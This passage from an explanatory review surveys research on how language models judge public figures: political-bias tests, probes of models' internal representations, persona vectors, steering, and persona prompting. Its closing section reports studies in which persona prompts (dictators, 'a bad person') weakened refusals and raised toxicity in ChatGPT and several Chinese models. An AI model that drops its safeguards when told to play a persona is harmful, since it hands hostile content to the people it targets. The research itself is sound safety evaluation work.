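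The co-author Tijl De Bie told PsyPost that the models' viewpoints align "fairly strikingly" with the views people commonly attribute to their creators (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). Gemini and Grok fit that description, but the other American models fit it less well. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini, a grouping few people in 2024 would have guessed from the companies' public images.

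### How far to trust the scores

The most obvious weakness is that each model grades its own text. A model could write a hostile description of a Hong Kong activist and then rate it "neutral", and the activist would get 0.5, the same score as if the description had been even-handed. Buyl and colleagues considered having a single model do all the grading, but that model's ideology would then have affected every score. Having every model grade every description would have been very expensive and would have complicated the statistics, but they could have tried this on a small sample, with the names removed.

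Removing the names matters because a name can change how a model interprets a text. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences from news reports and asked seven models what attitude each sentence expressed towards the person. The answers varied with the name for every model and in every language tested. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore criticise the two-stage test, in which a model's bias in writing may combine with its bias in grading.

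*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that self-grading doesn't fully explain why models favour some public figures over others. It used GPT-4o mini to grade what various chatbots had written about 290 public figures, so no chatbot had to grade its own text. The chatbots generally wrote more positively about figures left of centre than about those right of centre, though this result depends on GPT-4o mini's judgment.

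Another problem is that the discarded answers were not random. Gemini's content filter blocked its description of Jeffrey Epstein. YandexGPT answered a question in Russian about Hunter Biden with a link to search results. GigaChat, another Russian model, described the opposition leader Alexei Navalny but would not rate the description. A Russian model's refusal to discuss Navalny may reveal more about the model than any rating would, but the scores exclude such refusals.

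Scores from different languages are hard to compare directly. Average ratings were higher in Arabic and Chinese and lowest in Russian, which could reflect real differences of opinion, the choice of people or a tendency toward more polite answers in some languages. Buyl and colleagues therefore compared relative differences. Subtracting each language's average would have put the Chinese score for Winton below the English one, although both were already at the maximum. Because the comparison is relative, the results can't establish whether any one model approves of any one person.

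The 1850 cut-off is reasonable for a study of modern politics, but it excludes Lincoln, Napoleon, Columbus and Genghis Khan. It also excludes Salieri, who would be a useful case because his legend differs from his record. Reputations that are centuries old may vary less between models because less is at stake, or more because national schoolbooks disagree, and the study can't show which.

### Language, training text and the developer's choices

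Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, since most developers reveal little about how they make their models. In their comparison of China and the United States, both the language and the developer differ. Even if the language were the same, a developer's influence could come from the text it selected for pretraining, from post-training or from rules added later.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, separated two of these by testing seven models before and after post-training, using countries rather than people. In one story, a country's military aircraft enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down, killing the crew. The model must say which country acted more justifiably. Each country takes each role, and a separate question asks which acted less justifiably, so a model that merely prefers defenders or the first option would not appear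 to favour a country.

Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral between countries. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose log-odds of preferring China went from −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, so six of the seven changed in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country.

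The title is stronger than this evidence supports. The experiment covers only seven model families, and only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a pretrained model may also have learned national preferences that a forced choice between A and B does not reveal. Post-training might then be selecting among views already in the pretraining text. That would fit the persona selection account, but the experiment doesn't test it.

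The language of the prompt had an uneven effect. Mistral's French model favoured France when questioned in French but disfavoured it in English. Chinese prompts made five of the seven post-trained models more favourable to China and the other two less favourable. On average, the shift was not clearly larger than in the same models before post-training. Developers' choices can evidently produce national preferences. They could plausibly produce preferences about individual politicians too, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with politicians' names.

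### Is there a neutral way to describe someone?

Buyl and colleagues avoid calling any model biased, because that would require an unbiased position to compare it with. They draw on Michel Foucault, Antonio Gramsci and Chantal Mouffe, philosophers who doubted that ideological neutrality is possible or even desirable. De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". He said a model can present several viewpoints, but it still has to select what to emphasise.

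This argument is persuasive for biographies. A paragraph on Churchill can cover his defiance in 1940, the Bengal famine and his views on empire, but the writer has to decide what order to put them in and how many sentences to give each. Two historians who agree on every fact could decide differently, and there is no formula for determining who is right.

The argument is weaker as an empirical one. Buyl and colleagues suggest that their results support the philosophers, but models would disagree with one another even if a neutral position existed, because the 19 developers could each miss it in a different way. The study also relies on a standard meant to hold for every model, since it discards descriptions that don't match Wikipedia. A biography of Stalin that left out the purges would be worse than one that included them, even if it were called another perspective.

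For some tasks, neutrality is easy to define. Elbouanani and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that somebody "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". Whoever the somebody is, the sentence expresses the same attitude, so a fair model should give the same answer for every name. They measure departures from this with

IC = (1/*m*) Σ *H*(*Yᵢ*),

where *m* is the number of sentences, *Yᵢ* is the set of answers that sentence *i* receives with different names, and *H* is their entropy, a measure of how mixed they are. If all 1,319 names produce "positive", the entropy is 0. If half produce "positive" and half "negative", it is 1 (using logarithms to base 2).

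No model scored 0. The models rated the sentences more favourably when they named left-wing and centrist politicians, and less favourably when they named right-wing and especially far-right ones. This effect was stronger in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family. When the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones, the answers became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. The sentences came with correct answers, so the gains in accuracy show that what the models had learned about the politicians had caused some errors.

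A name's effect on a model's answer is harder to interpret when the name might be relevant. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) had models score the same policies with different countries endorsing them. GPT-5's average score was 80.5 when the endorser was the United States and 63.2 when it was Russia. Claude Sonnet's fell from 72.0 to 56.9, while the Chinese model DeepSeek did not show the same clear divide. These gaps could be prejudice, but a reasonable person might also take Russia's support for a security policy as a clue to what the policy would do. We can't tell which explanation is right from a test that swaps names.

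The dispute depends a good deal on the task. A person's name should not affect how a model classifies a sentence or marks an essay. But when a user says "Tell me about Churchill", the answer should depend on who is named. Accuracy rules out some answers, though De Bie is right that many different ones can be accurate.

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models American, British, Soviet and Chinese versions of disputed historical events. The models favoured particular countries' versions, and simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect.

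Buyl and colleagues worry that a government with the power to enforce neutrality would use it against views it dislikes, and they would rather see developers disclose their choices and regulators prevent monopolies. De Bie compares this to press freedom. Their policy conclusion doesn't depend on the claim that neutrality can't be defined, and one can accept it and still want developers to fix the errors that name-swapping exposes.

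### Newer models and other questions

The models in the two-stage test are now two years old. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, most of them newer, on the current leaders of 197 countries. They used 39 questions adapted from opinion polls, such as whether the model approved of a leader's handling of the economy, rather than free descriptions. They scored the answers from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). The table shows how much higher the average score was for leaders of democracies than for leaders of authoritarian states.

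| Model | Gap in English | Gap in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.19 | 0.04 |

All eight models, including the two Chinese ones, preferred democratic leaders to authoritarian ones in both English and Mandarin. The gap was smaller in Mandarin for every model except Gemini and Grok. Claude and Grok refused to answer so often that their figures are less reliable. Every model rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English. Most rated democratic leaders higher too, so some of the change may reflect the generally more positive Chinese answers that Buyl and colleagues noticed.

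Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked models "Who is a Cuban role model?" and the same question about 221 other nationalities. Of the political figures the models named, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 36% as authoritarian when the question was in English and 42% when it was in Mandarin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers included Fidel Castro, and Gemini's included Bashar al-Assad. The same models had rated authoritarian leaders lower than democratic ones when asked about them directly.

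The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Asking about every nationality means getting a name from every country, and in many countries the most famous politician is a former ruler. When the researchers specified that a role model should be someone who benefits others, the models named authoritarian figures less often, but still named some. Their answers seem to reflect partly who is famous and partly who is admired.

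Fame probably also explains some of the results in *One world, one opinion?* (2024), which records whom models name in various fields. Gandhi appeared in 70% of the answers about leaders, Nelson Mandela in 61% and Churchill in 48%. All three are widely admired, but they are also among the people most written about. A list of names can't separate admiration from fame, whereas a rating of each person can at least be limited to one of them.

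The most recent evidence is about politicians' actions. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini Flash 3.6 and a Mistral chatbot to score 40 actions of the last four American administrations. The chatbots scored the actions twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, on a scale from −5 (great long-term harm to the American population) to +5 (great benefit). The average scores were +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for Trump's in his first term and −2.95 for Trump's in his second. Every chatbot ranked the four administrations in this order, and two chatbots asked on the same day disagreed about whether an action was good or bad only about 4% of the time.

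This agreement contrasts with the wide differences that Buyl and colleagues found, but this study covered a much narrower range of developers, with no Chinese, Russian or Arab company and no xAI. Mistral's answers also shifted in the middle of the month when the company changed its chat service, so a chatbot's scores may describe a system that users no longer get under that name.

In principle, scoring actions measures a president's record rather than his reputation. Vasilyev told the chatbots to judge each action on its merits and ignore their overall view of the administration. But if a chatbot recognises a policy as Trump's or Obama's, its view of the president may still affect the score, and this halo effect would be indistinguishable from a considered judgment of the policy. Swapping the presidents' names could test for the effect, but only with obscure decisions that a chatbot doesn't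 already connect with anyone, not famous ones like the Affordable Care Act.

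## Reading reputations from a model's internal representations

A chatbot may encode a judgment of someone even if it declines to give one. Researchers can look for that judgment without asking the chatbot anything, by checking whether the numbers the model computes for a person's name predict what people think of that person.

### Predicting ratings from a name alone

Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, did this with GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, before they questioned GPT-4. They took the 300 people in the Pantheon database with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, excluding anyone born before 1900 and capping artists at 100. Each of 600 online participants rated ten random figures for likability and the five personality traits, and could skip people they didn't know. The researchers then dropped 74 figures with fewer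 than ten raters, leaving 226.

GPT-3's embedding of a name has 12,288 numbers. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that came close to the average human rating. With 12,288 weights to choose and only 226 people, ordinary regression could match any set of ratings perfectly, even random ones. They therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* and a constant *b* to minimise

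Σ (*yᵢ* − *b* − *w·xᵢ*)² + *λ*‖*w*‖²,

where *xᵢ* is the embedding of the *i*th name and *yᵢ* is that person's average rating. The second term penalises large weights, and *λ* sets how heavily.

They tested the result by cross-validation. They split the names into 20 groups of 11 or 12, fitted the weights on 19 groups and predicted the ratings for the remaining one, and repeated this for each group. They chose *λ* in the same way within each training set, so the test names influenced neither the weights nor *λ*.

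The correlations between predictions and ratings ran from 0.70 for extraversion to 0.80 for agreeableness. These figures understate the accuracy somewhat, because an average of about 19 raters is a noisy measure of public opinion, and even a perfect predictor of that opinion would not match it exactly. To allow for the noise, Cao and Kosinski divided each correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which measures how well one half of the raters agrees with the other half. For extraversion, with a reliability near 0.80, this gives

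0.70 / √0.80 ≈ 0.70 / 0.894 ≈ 0.78.

After the correction, the results ranged from 0.78 for extraversion to 0.88 for openness. These figures estimate how well the predictions would match the average rating from a very large number of raters, which nobody collected.

The study provides little evidence about earlier historical figures. Its birth-year cut-off of 1900 excludes Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Gandhi and Einstein, as well as Lincoln and Salieri. Of the 13 figures listed earlier from the survey by Hanke and colleagues, only Mother Teresa, George W. Bush, Saddam Hussein and Osama bin Laden were born late enough. The researchers chose the cut-off because they doubted that raters would know earlier figures well, not because they doubted the model. With raters who know some history, the method could extend to Napoleon or Columbus.

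### Moral judgment or general liking?

GPT-3's embeddings evidently contain information about how people regard public figures, but this information may not be moral judgment. The raters were not asked about morality, and their ratings show a strong halo effect, with a correlation of 0.89 between likability and agreeableness. A formula that captured only how much people like someone would therefore also seem to predict agreeableness.

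Cao and Kosinski published enough correlations to check this. The table compares the formula fitted to each trait with the one fitted to likability alone. All figures are uncorrected.

| Trait | Correlation with likability in human ratings | Accuracy of the formula fitted to this trait | Accuracy of the likability formula on this trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Emotional stability | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
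| Openness | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Extraversion | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The embeddings contain information about more than likability, since the likability formula was useless for predicting extraversion. But it predicted agreeableness, the trait closest to moral goodness, nearly as well as the formula made for that trait.

The researchers also removed from each trait whatever likability, gender and birth year could account for, and fitted new formulas to what was left. Corrected accuracy fell to between 0.53 (emotional stability) and 0.70 (extraversion), so likability and demographics can't explain all of the original result. But this control removes too much for a study of moral reputation. People dislike Charles Manson because of the murders, so subtracting likability also subtracts most of the moral judgment. Likability has a correlation of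 0.89 with agreeableness, which means it accounts for 0.89², or 79%, of the variation in that trait and leaves at most 21%, some of which is noise.

The names at the extremes suggest that predicted likability follows moral reputation more closely at the bottom of the list than at the top. The ten figures with the lowest predicted likability were all murderers, terrorists, cult leaders or dictators. The ten with the highest included Rosa Parks and Nelson Mandela, but also the actor Simon Pegg and the wildlife presenter Steve Irwin. Anne Frank ranked first, even though her name appears in grim texts. Predicted agreeableness was a poorer guide to morality among the lowest-ranked figures, where the talent-show judge Simon Cowell appeared alongside bin Laden and Saddam.

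A direct test would be to collect ratings of both morality and likability, then focus on people for whom the two differ, such as charming swindlers and abrasive reformers. A probe for moral reputation should rank the reformers higher even if people like the swindlers more.

### How models separate moral goodness from other kinds

Experiments on sentences and concepts, rather than people, suggest that models represent moral goodness separately from other good qualities, but only partly. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked for the moral foundations, the distinct concerns (such as care, fairness and loyalty) into which some psychologists divide morality. In the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2, each foundation had its own direction in the activations. Where these directions were furthest apart, their average cosine was about 0.22 (1 would mean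 identical directions, and 0 perpendicular ones). The directions therefore had something in common but were mostly distinct, whereas a single detector of good and bad would have made them nearly parallel.

Moral value can also affect a model's judgments of unrelated qualities such as grammar. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences describing good and bad deeds, with and without grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05, while those from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model, correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to +10, Qwen rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 and that of another about paying for clean water in villages at 9.29.

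Bad deeds lowered the grammar ratings, but bad grammar hardly changed the moral ones. The commercial models in the study did not make this mistake, but several, including GPT-5.4 nano, rated objects as worth less when the sentence mentioned them alongside a harmful act. Cho and colleagues found a moral direction in some of the open models by subtracting the average activations for 48 bad actions from those for 48 good ones. When they reversed the activations along this direction, the ratings of grammar and price became more accurate, so the moral information had been distorting them.

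These deeds were anonymous, but names could plausibly have the same effect. A model that marks down the grammar of a sentence about cruelty might also mark down an essay with a cruel man's name on it, which would be a halo effect with a specifically moral source.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found something closer to a single scale. They had a larger Qwen model support or oppose 175 statements on contested topics, then took the main direction from a principal component analysis of its activations. A statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer. It also correlated at 0.995 with a direction that separated true from false statements about alphabetical order, such as whether *a* comes before *b*. A direction that seems to represent "good" might therefore represent "yes", at least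 when researchers measure activations just before the model answers. The GPT-3 study avoids this problem because its researchers didn't ask the model a question.

The disagreement is partly about method. Principal component analysis picks out what a set of activations has in common, while probes trained on separate moral concerns pick out differences among the activations. A model could easily have one strong evaluative direction as well as several weaker ones for particular virtues. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 scales, such as good–bad and soft–hard, from the activations of Llama models. If the scales had been unrelated, each principal component would have accounted for about 3% of the variation among them. The first three components together accounted for over 45% in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger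 one. In both the models and a survey of Americans, the largest component ran roughly from good to bad.

### Directions for traits of character

Impressions of people may have more structure than impressions of words. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared how people and a small Qwen model (2.5-7B) relate 385 personality traits to one another. The human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. Two traits count as related if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

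The researchers wrote ten situations for each trait and had the model respond to them as characters from each end of the scale. One instruction was "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". They averaged the model's activations over the replies from each end and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a trait direction, a list of 3,584 numbers. They then calculated the similarity of each pair of directions, which gave 73,920 values to compare with the human data.

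The two sets of relationships correlated at 0.77. Near-synonyms inflate that figure, because any competent model will treat "kind" and "compassionate" alike. When the researchers excluded pairs from the same group of near-synonyms, the correlation was still 0.71. They had also used the human ratings to pick the example characters, so some human judgment entered the model's set of relationships. On 220 traits where they could compare methods, the match was 0.78 with the characters' names and 0.64 with only the trait words, so most of the structure appeared without the names.

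Two main axes accounted for 59% of the variation among the directions. The larger concerned intellectual competence, with scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy, and the other concerned warmth, with scales such as kind–cruel and forgiving–vengeful. In the 1960s, psychologists had found the same two axes in people's impressions of one another. If the model encoded only a general liking or disliking of people, one axis should have dominated, with clever and kind at the same end. A model that separates competence from warmth could represent Hitler as cruel without representing him as stupid. Moral goodness probably lies mostly along the warmth axis, but not entirely, because a person can be honest and still be cold.

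Geng and colleagues then used the directions to read personality from dialogue, comparing the model's activations on quotations from 256 new characters with the human ratings. The correlation for a typical character was 0.33 across all the traits and 0.40 across the 195 traits on which the model's structure best matched the human one. On those 195 traits, the correlation was negative for 7% of the characters, because they talk differently from how they behave. For example, people see Little John as a warm companion, but his blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested.

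The same problem would affect historical figures. A tyrant who gave gracious speeches could be rated favorably, because the method relies on a person's words rather than their reputation. The study also used only fictional characters and one model, and the researchers did not test whether the model uses the structure they found.

Frising and Balcells (2025) also used fictional characters in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They had Llama 3.3 70B complete a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 characters and explain its answers. They then gave the model these explanations as descriptions to follow, asked it everyday questions, and fitted directions that predicted the questionnaire scores from its activations. The directions also separated adjectives for opposite ends of a trait, even though the researchers had not used those adjectives in the fitting.

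But these scores reflect the model's prediction of how a character would describe himself. When it answered as the gangster Tony Soprano, it disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" and mentioned his loyalty to family and friends. As Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, it strongly agreed. A probe trained on such answers could give a ruthless man a high score for kindness if he sees himself as kind. To measure his moral reputation, researchers would need other people's ratings of him.

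### When these directions appear in training

A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a disposition, such as being evil, humorous or too eager to agree. Researchers find it much as they find a trait direction, by comparing text in which the model shows the disposition with text in which it does not. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four such vectors in copies of OLMo-3 7B saved at 17 points in its pretraining.

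Copies of a model saved early in pretraining cannot follow chat instructions, so the researchers gave them descriptions of an invented man called Alex, who in one version "operates with intent to cause harm". They had each copy continue a story about what Alex would do and kept only continuations that made sense and showed the trait. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, because this method only works once a model can write coherently. The evil vector reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector was still weak at the end.

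Vectors from these early copies also steered the finished chatbot. Adding the early evil vector to its activations made its answers to neutral questions more evil, as graded by another model. Post-training weakened the effect, mainly at the stage where developers train the model to prefer some replies over others. This supports the persona selection model, in which characters come from pretraining and post-training selects among them.

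The evidence is weaker for the claim that the same direction persists throughout. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so 0.3 is a meaningful similarity. But most of the vector could have changed while the part that makes answers sound evil remained.

These results don't show when during training a model learns anyone's reputation, because Alex had none until the prompt supplied one. A model can presumably learn what cruelty is from a small amount of text, but it needs text about Stalin in particular to associate him with cruelty. Researchers could test this by checking when, across the same saved copies, the activations for his name begin to point in the evil direction.

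### Reading politicians' ideology

Studies of politicians use real people's names and an outside measure of what those people did. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three small open models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians (the president and everyone who served in Congress from 2019 to 2021). They recorded the activations of the models' attention heads, which draw information from earlier words. They then trained probes on these activations to predict each politician's position on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Political scientists calculate these positions from votes.

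The best probe in each model put politicians left out of its training in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of about 0.85 to 0.86, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Because the scores come from votes, these probes predicted part of the politicians' records. The politicians' reputations are so similar to their records in this respect that the probes can't show whether the models learned the reputations or the records.

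A probe could also achieve a high correlation by detecting only party. Suppose two parties are equal in size and every Republican votes more conservatively than every Democrat. A predictor that used only each politician's party would have a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87. The reported correlation therefore does not show that a probe can tell a moderate from a hardliner in the same party. A probe for moral reputation could similarly score well by detecting only "dictator" or "humanitarian". It should also be tested on ordering figures within a group, for instance on whether it places Hitler below Genghis Khan, as the students in the survey did.

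The models might simply have memorised published voting scores, so the researchers applied the same probes, without retraining, while the models wrote as 400 news outlets. Their predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human analysts' ratings of the outlets' political slant. The probes had evidently found something more general than a list of politicians' scores, though it could still be a coarse distinction between left and right.

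A probe may find information that a model's answers don't show. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), the political scientist Wendy Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and asked it to name each author's party. It was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on the model's activations did much better. When one Republican and one Democratic tweet are picked at random, the probe scores the Republican tweet as more Republican about 94% of the time.

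The two percentages measure different things, and the comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled tweets, while the model had to answer without examples. Even so, the comparison suggests that a model may store more than its answers show. A chatbot that fails to state a minor politician's reputation might still have a good representation of it.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

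A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may do nothing with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, gives two reasons for caution. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property, as the length of a politician's name might correlate with nationality. Or it may have found the right property in one part of the model, but later stages do not use it.

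Researchers have a check for each problem. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks, in which a probe has to learn random labels for the same words. If it learns these nearly as well as the real ones, its success comes from memorising words. To test for use, researchers can remove the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace the activations *h* with

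*h* − (*h·v*)*v*,

which leaves everything except the component along *v* unchanged.

Steering adds to the component along *v*. If the output changes, the model can respond to that direction, but it may not rely on it without intervention. Removing the component tests whether the model's ordinary answer depended on it. If the answer does not change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may also store the same information elsewhere.

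A probe's direction can affect a model's answers even if some parts of that direction have little effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements whose direction was already known to affect the answers of Google's Gemma 2. They broke the activations down into thousands of features and ranked them in two ways, by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for features that were important only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

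Tam's work shows that information can be read from a model's activations, and even steered, without having much effect on normal answers. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, she had the model complete the words "Bernie Sanders represents". When she pushed the activations to the left, it called him "a champion of the working class", and when she pushed them to the right, it placed him with "the radical left". When she removed the partisan direction, it described his office and his candidacy in neutral terms, but its completion about Medicare for All still attacked the policy.

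*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the same model with its pretrained version on 84 prompts. The pretrained version took sides, for instance calling Donald Trump's presidency "a disaster for the environment", while the post-trained version listed key events of his presidency. The post-trained version still had a partisan direction that worked for steering, but five features linked to partisan arguments were never active on these prompts. Tam concludes that post-training cuts the connection between partisan knowledge and output without erasing the knowledge.

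That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Tam found the direction in the post-trained model and warns that it may not measure partisanship in the pretrained one, so the comparison between them is uncertain. She also picked the five features by reading tweets, so other features could still have an effect. But moral reputations could well be similar. A researcher might read Stalin's reputation from a chatbot's activations, and steer with it, even though it has no effect on the chatbot's advice about a flatmate.

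The effect of steering also varies with the task. Kim and colleagues steered their three models along the ideology direction as the models wrote short statements on nine political issues. Steering strength correlated with the text's political slant at 0.61 in one model but only about 0.4 in the other two, and the effect was clearest for immigration and abortion. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that steering along such directions influenced political bias detection more reliably than voting simulation.

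Frising and Balcells found that steering changed which five of ten statements about sociability the model chose for itself. But it had little influence on open-ended writing, and other information in the prompt could easily override it. A researcher who tested steering only with ratings and multiple-choice questions would probably overestimate its effect on ordinary conversation.

Steering rarely changes just one quality. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the activations for a word along one scale, then had the model rate the word on other scales. Those ratings moved too, roughly in proportion to how closely the scales were aligned. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" would probably also make the model rate it as softer. If pushing a persona towards "evil" makes its advice harsher, the cause could be a shift towards coldness or strength, which lie close to evil in the model, rather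 than a moral judgment.

None of these studies carried out all the steps needed to show that a model encodes a historical figure's moral reputation and acts on it. Researchers would need to train a probe on moral ratings of many figures, test it on other names, and control for likability, occupation and period. They could then remove the probe's direction while the model judged or spoke as one of those people, and compare the effect with that of removing an unrelated direction. For Salieri, the probe's score would show whether the model places him nearer to the legend or the historical record, and removing the direction would show whether that placement affects how his persona treats a young rival.

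### Readings that change with the persona

All of this assumes that a direction keeps its meaning when the model takes on a persona. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) tested this by telling Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. It measured where 9,493 common words fell on a good–bad scale and a liberal–conservative scale, building both scales separately for each persona.

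With no instruction, a word's position on one scale was almost uncorrelated with its position on the other (0.02). With an instruction to be a helpful AI assistant, the correlation was 0.21. Words that leaned liberal also leaned good under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), while words that leaned conservative leaned good under the conservative persona (0.79). Seven other models changed in similar ways.

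The researchers also trained moral probes on uncontroversial examples, such as lying to a supervisor about being ill, without giving the model a persona. When they applied these probes to the model playing each political persona, the scores for contested actions, on topics such as abortion and gun ownership, shifted towards that persona's politics. But most of the relationships between meanings in the model stayed the same, and "kind" remained close to "good" under both personas.

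The result probably matters most for figures who divide opinion. A model might represent Anne Frank as good whichever American voter it imitates, but its representation of Columbus might change with the voter. The personas were political types, not individuals, but a model speaking as Stalin might also represent Trotsky, or Stalin himself, quite differently from the same model speaking as the assistant. A reading taken from the assistant would then be a poor guide to the persona, and researchers would need a new reading with the persona in place.

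## Telling a model to play a named historical figure

The most direct way to test whether a reputation affects a persona is to tell a model to play someone and see how it behaves. Researchers have done this since the first months of ChatGPT. At first they mostly measured how rude the characters were. More recently they have studied what the characters will agree to do.

### Rudeness in early ChatGPT

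*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) tested 90 personas on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The personas included 69 well-known people, 15 of them dictators, along with ordinary names and bare descriptions such as "a bad person". The system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a chatbot, told the model to speak exactly like the person and copy their style and vocabulary. The researchers had it say something, usually something bad, about 123 targets such as countries, religions and professions.

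An automatic classifier called Perspective scored each answer from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that would probably drive people out of a discussion. For each persona and target, the researchers took five answers and kept the highest score. They also recorded how often the model answered hostile requests instead of refusing them.

| Persona | Toxicity | Hostile requests answered |
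|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| Nelson Mandela | 0.13 | 42% |
| Jawaharlal Nehru | 0.14 | 54% |
| Winston Churchill | 0.23 | 74% |
| Journalists (average) | 0.29 | 70% |
| Richard Nixon | 0.35 | 75% |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |

The study's best-known result, a sixfold increase in toxicity, corresponds to bare descriptions such as "a terrible person" (toxicity 0.64). Telling the model to play a dictator increased toxicity less than fourfold on average.

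Deshpande and colleagues also asked for the probability that each persona was "good" or "bad". ChatGPT often declined to answer, so they asked an older OpenAI model. Its "bad" probabilities correlated at 0.7 with the toxicity of the personas, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. This is one of the few results that connect the reputation a model reports for a person with how a model behaves when playing that person.

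Toxicity is a poor measure of morality, though, because a tyrant with good manners would score low. Journalists scored well above the politicians from democracies, who averaged 0.18. Muhammad Ali's persona was about three times as toxic as the default, presumably because Ali was famous for taunting his opponents. The instruction asked for each person's style, so Nixon's score might reflect the way he talks on the White House tapes as much as his disgrace.

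The hostile requests also account for much of the toxicity. Asking the model to "Say something about" a target produced an average score of 0.17 across all the personas, compared with 0.28 for "Say something bad about" it. When the model finished sentences from an existing collection, dictator personas scored 0.16 and the default scored 0.09. Keeping the highest of five scores probably widened the gaps further, because a persona that rarely refuses has more chances to produce one very rude answer.

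Personas also weaken the safeguards of chatbots newer than GPT-3.5, by an amount that depends heavily on the model. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, repeated much of the experiment in Chinese on four Chinese models, leaving out personas they considered unsuitable in China. They divided the toxicity of each persona's answers by that of the same model's answers without a persona. For Alibaba's Qwen, the persona "hateful" produced a ratio of about 9 when the request asked for something toxic. Hunyuan, which refused most often, typically stayed between 1 and 1.3 even with strongly negative personas. Ernie's ratio exceeded 40 in one case, but only because its answers without a persona had close to zero toxicity. These ratios are for personas given only as descriptions, so they measure how much a model's safeguards weaken rather than how it judges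 any historical figure.

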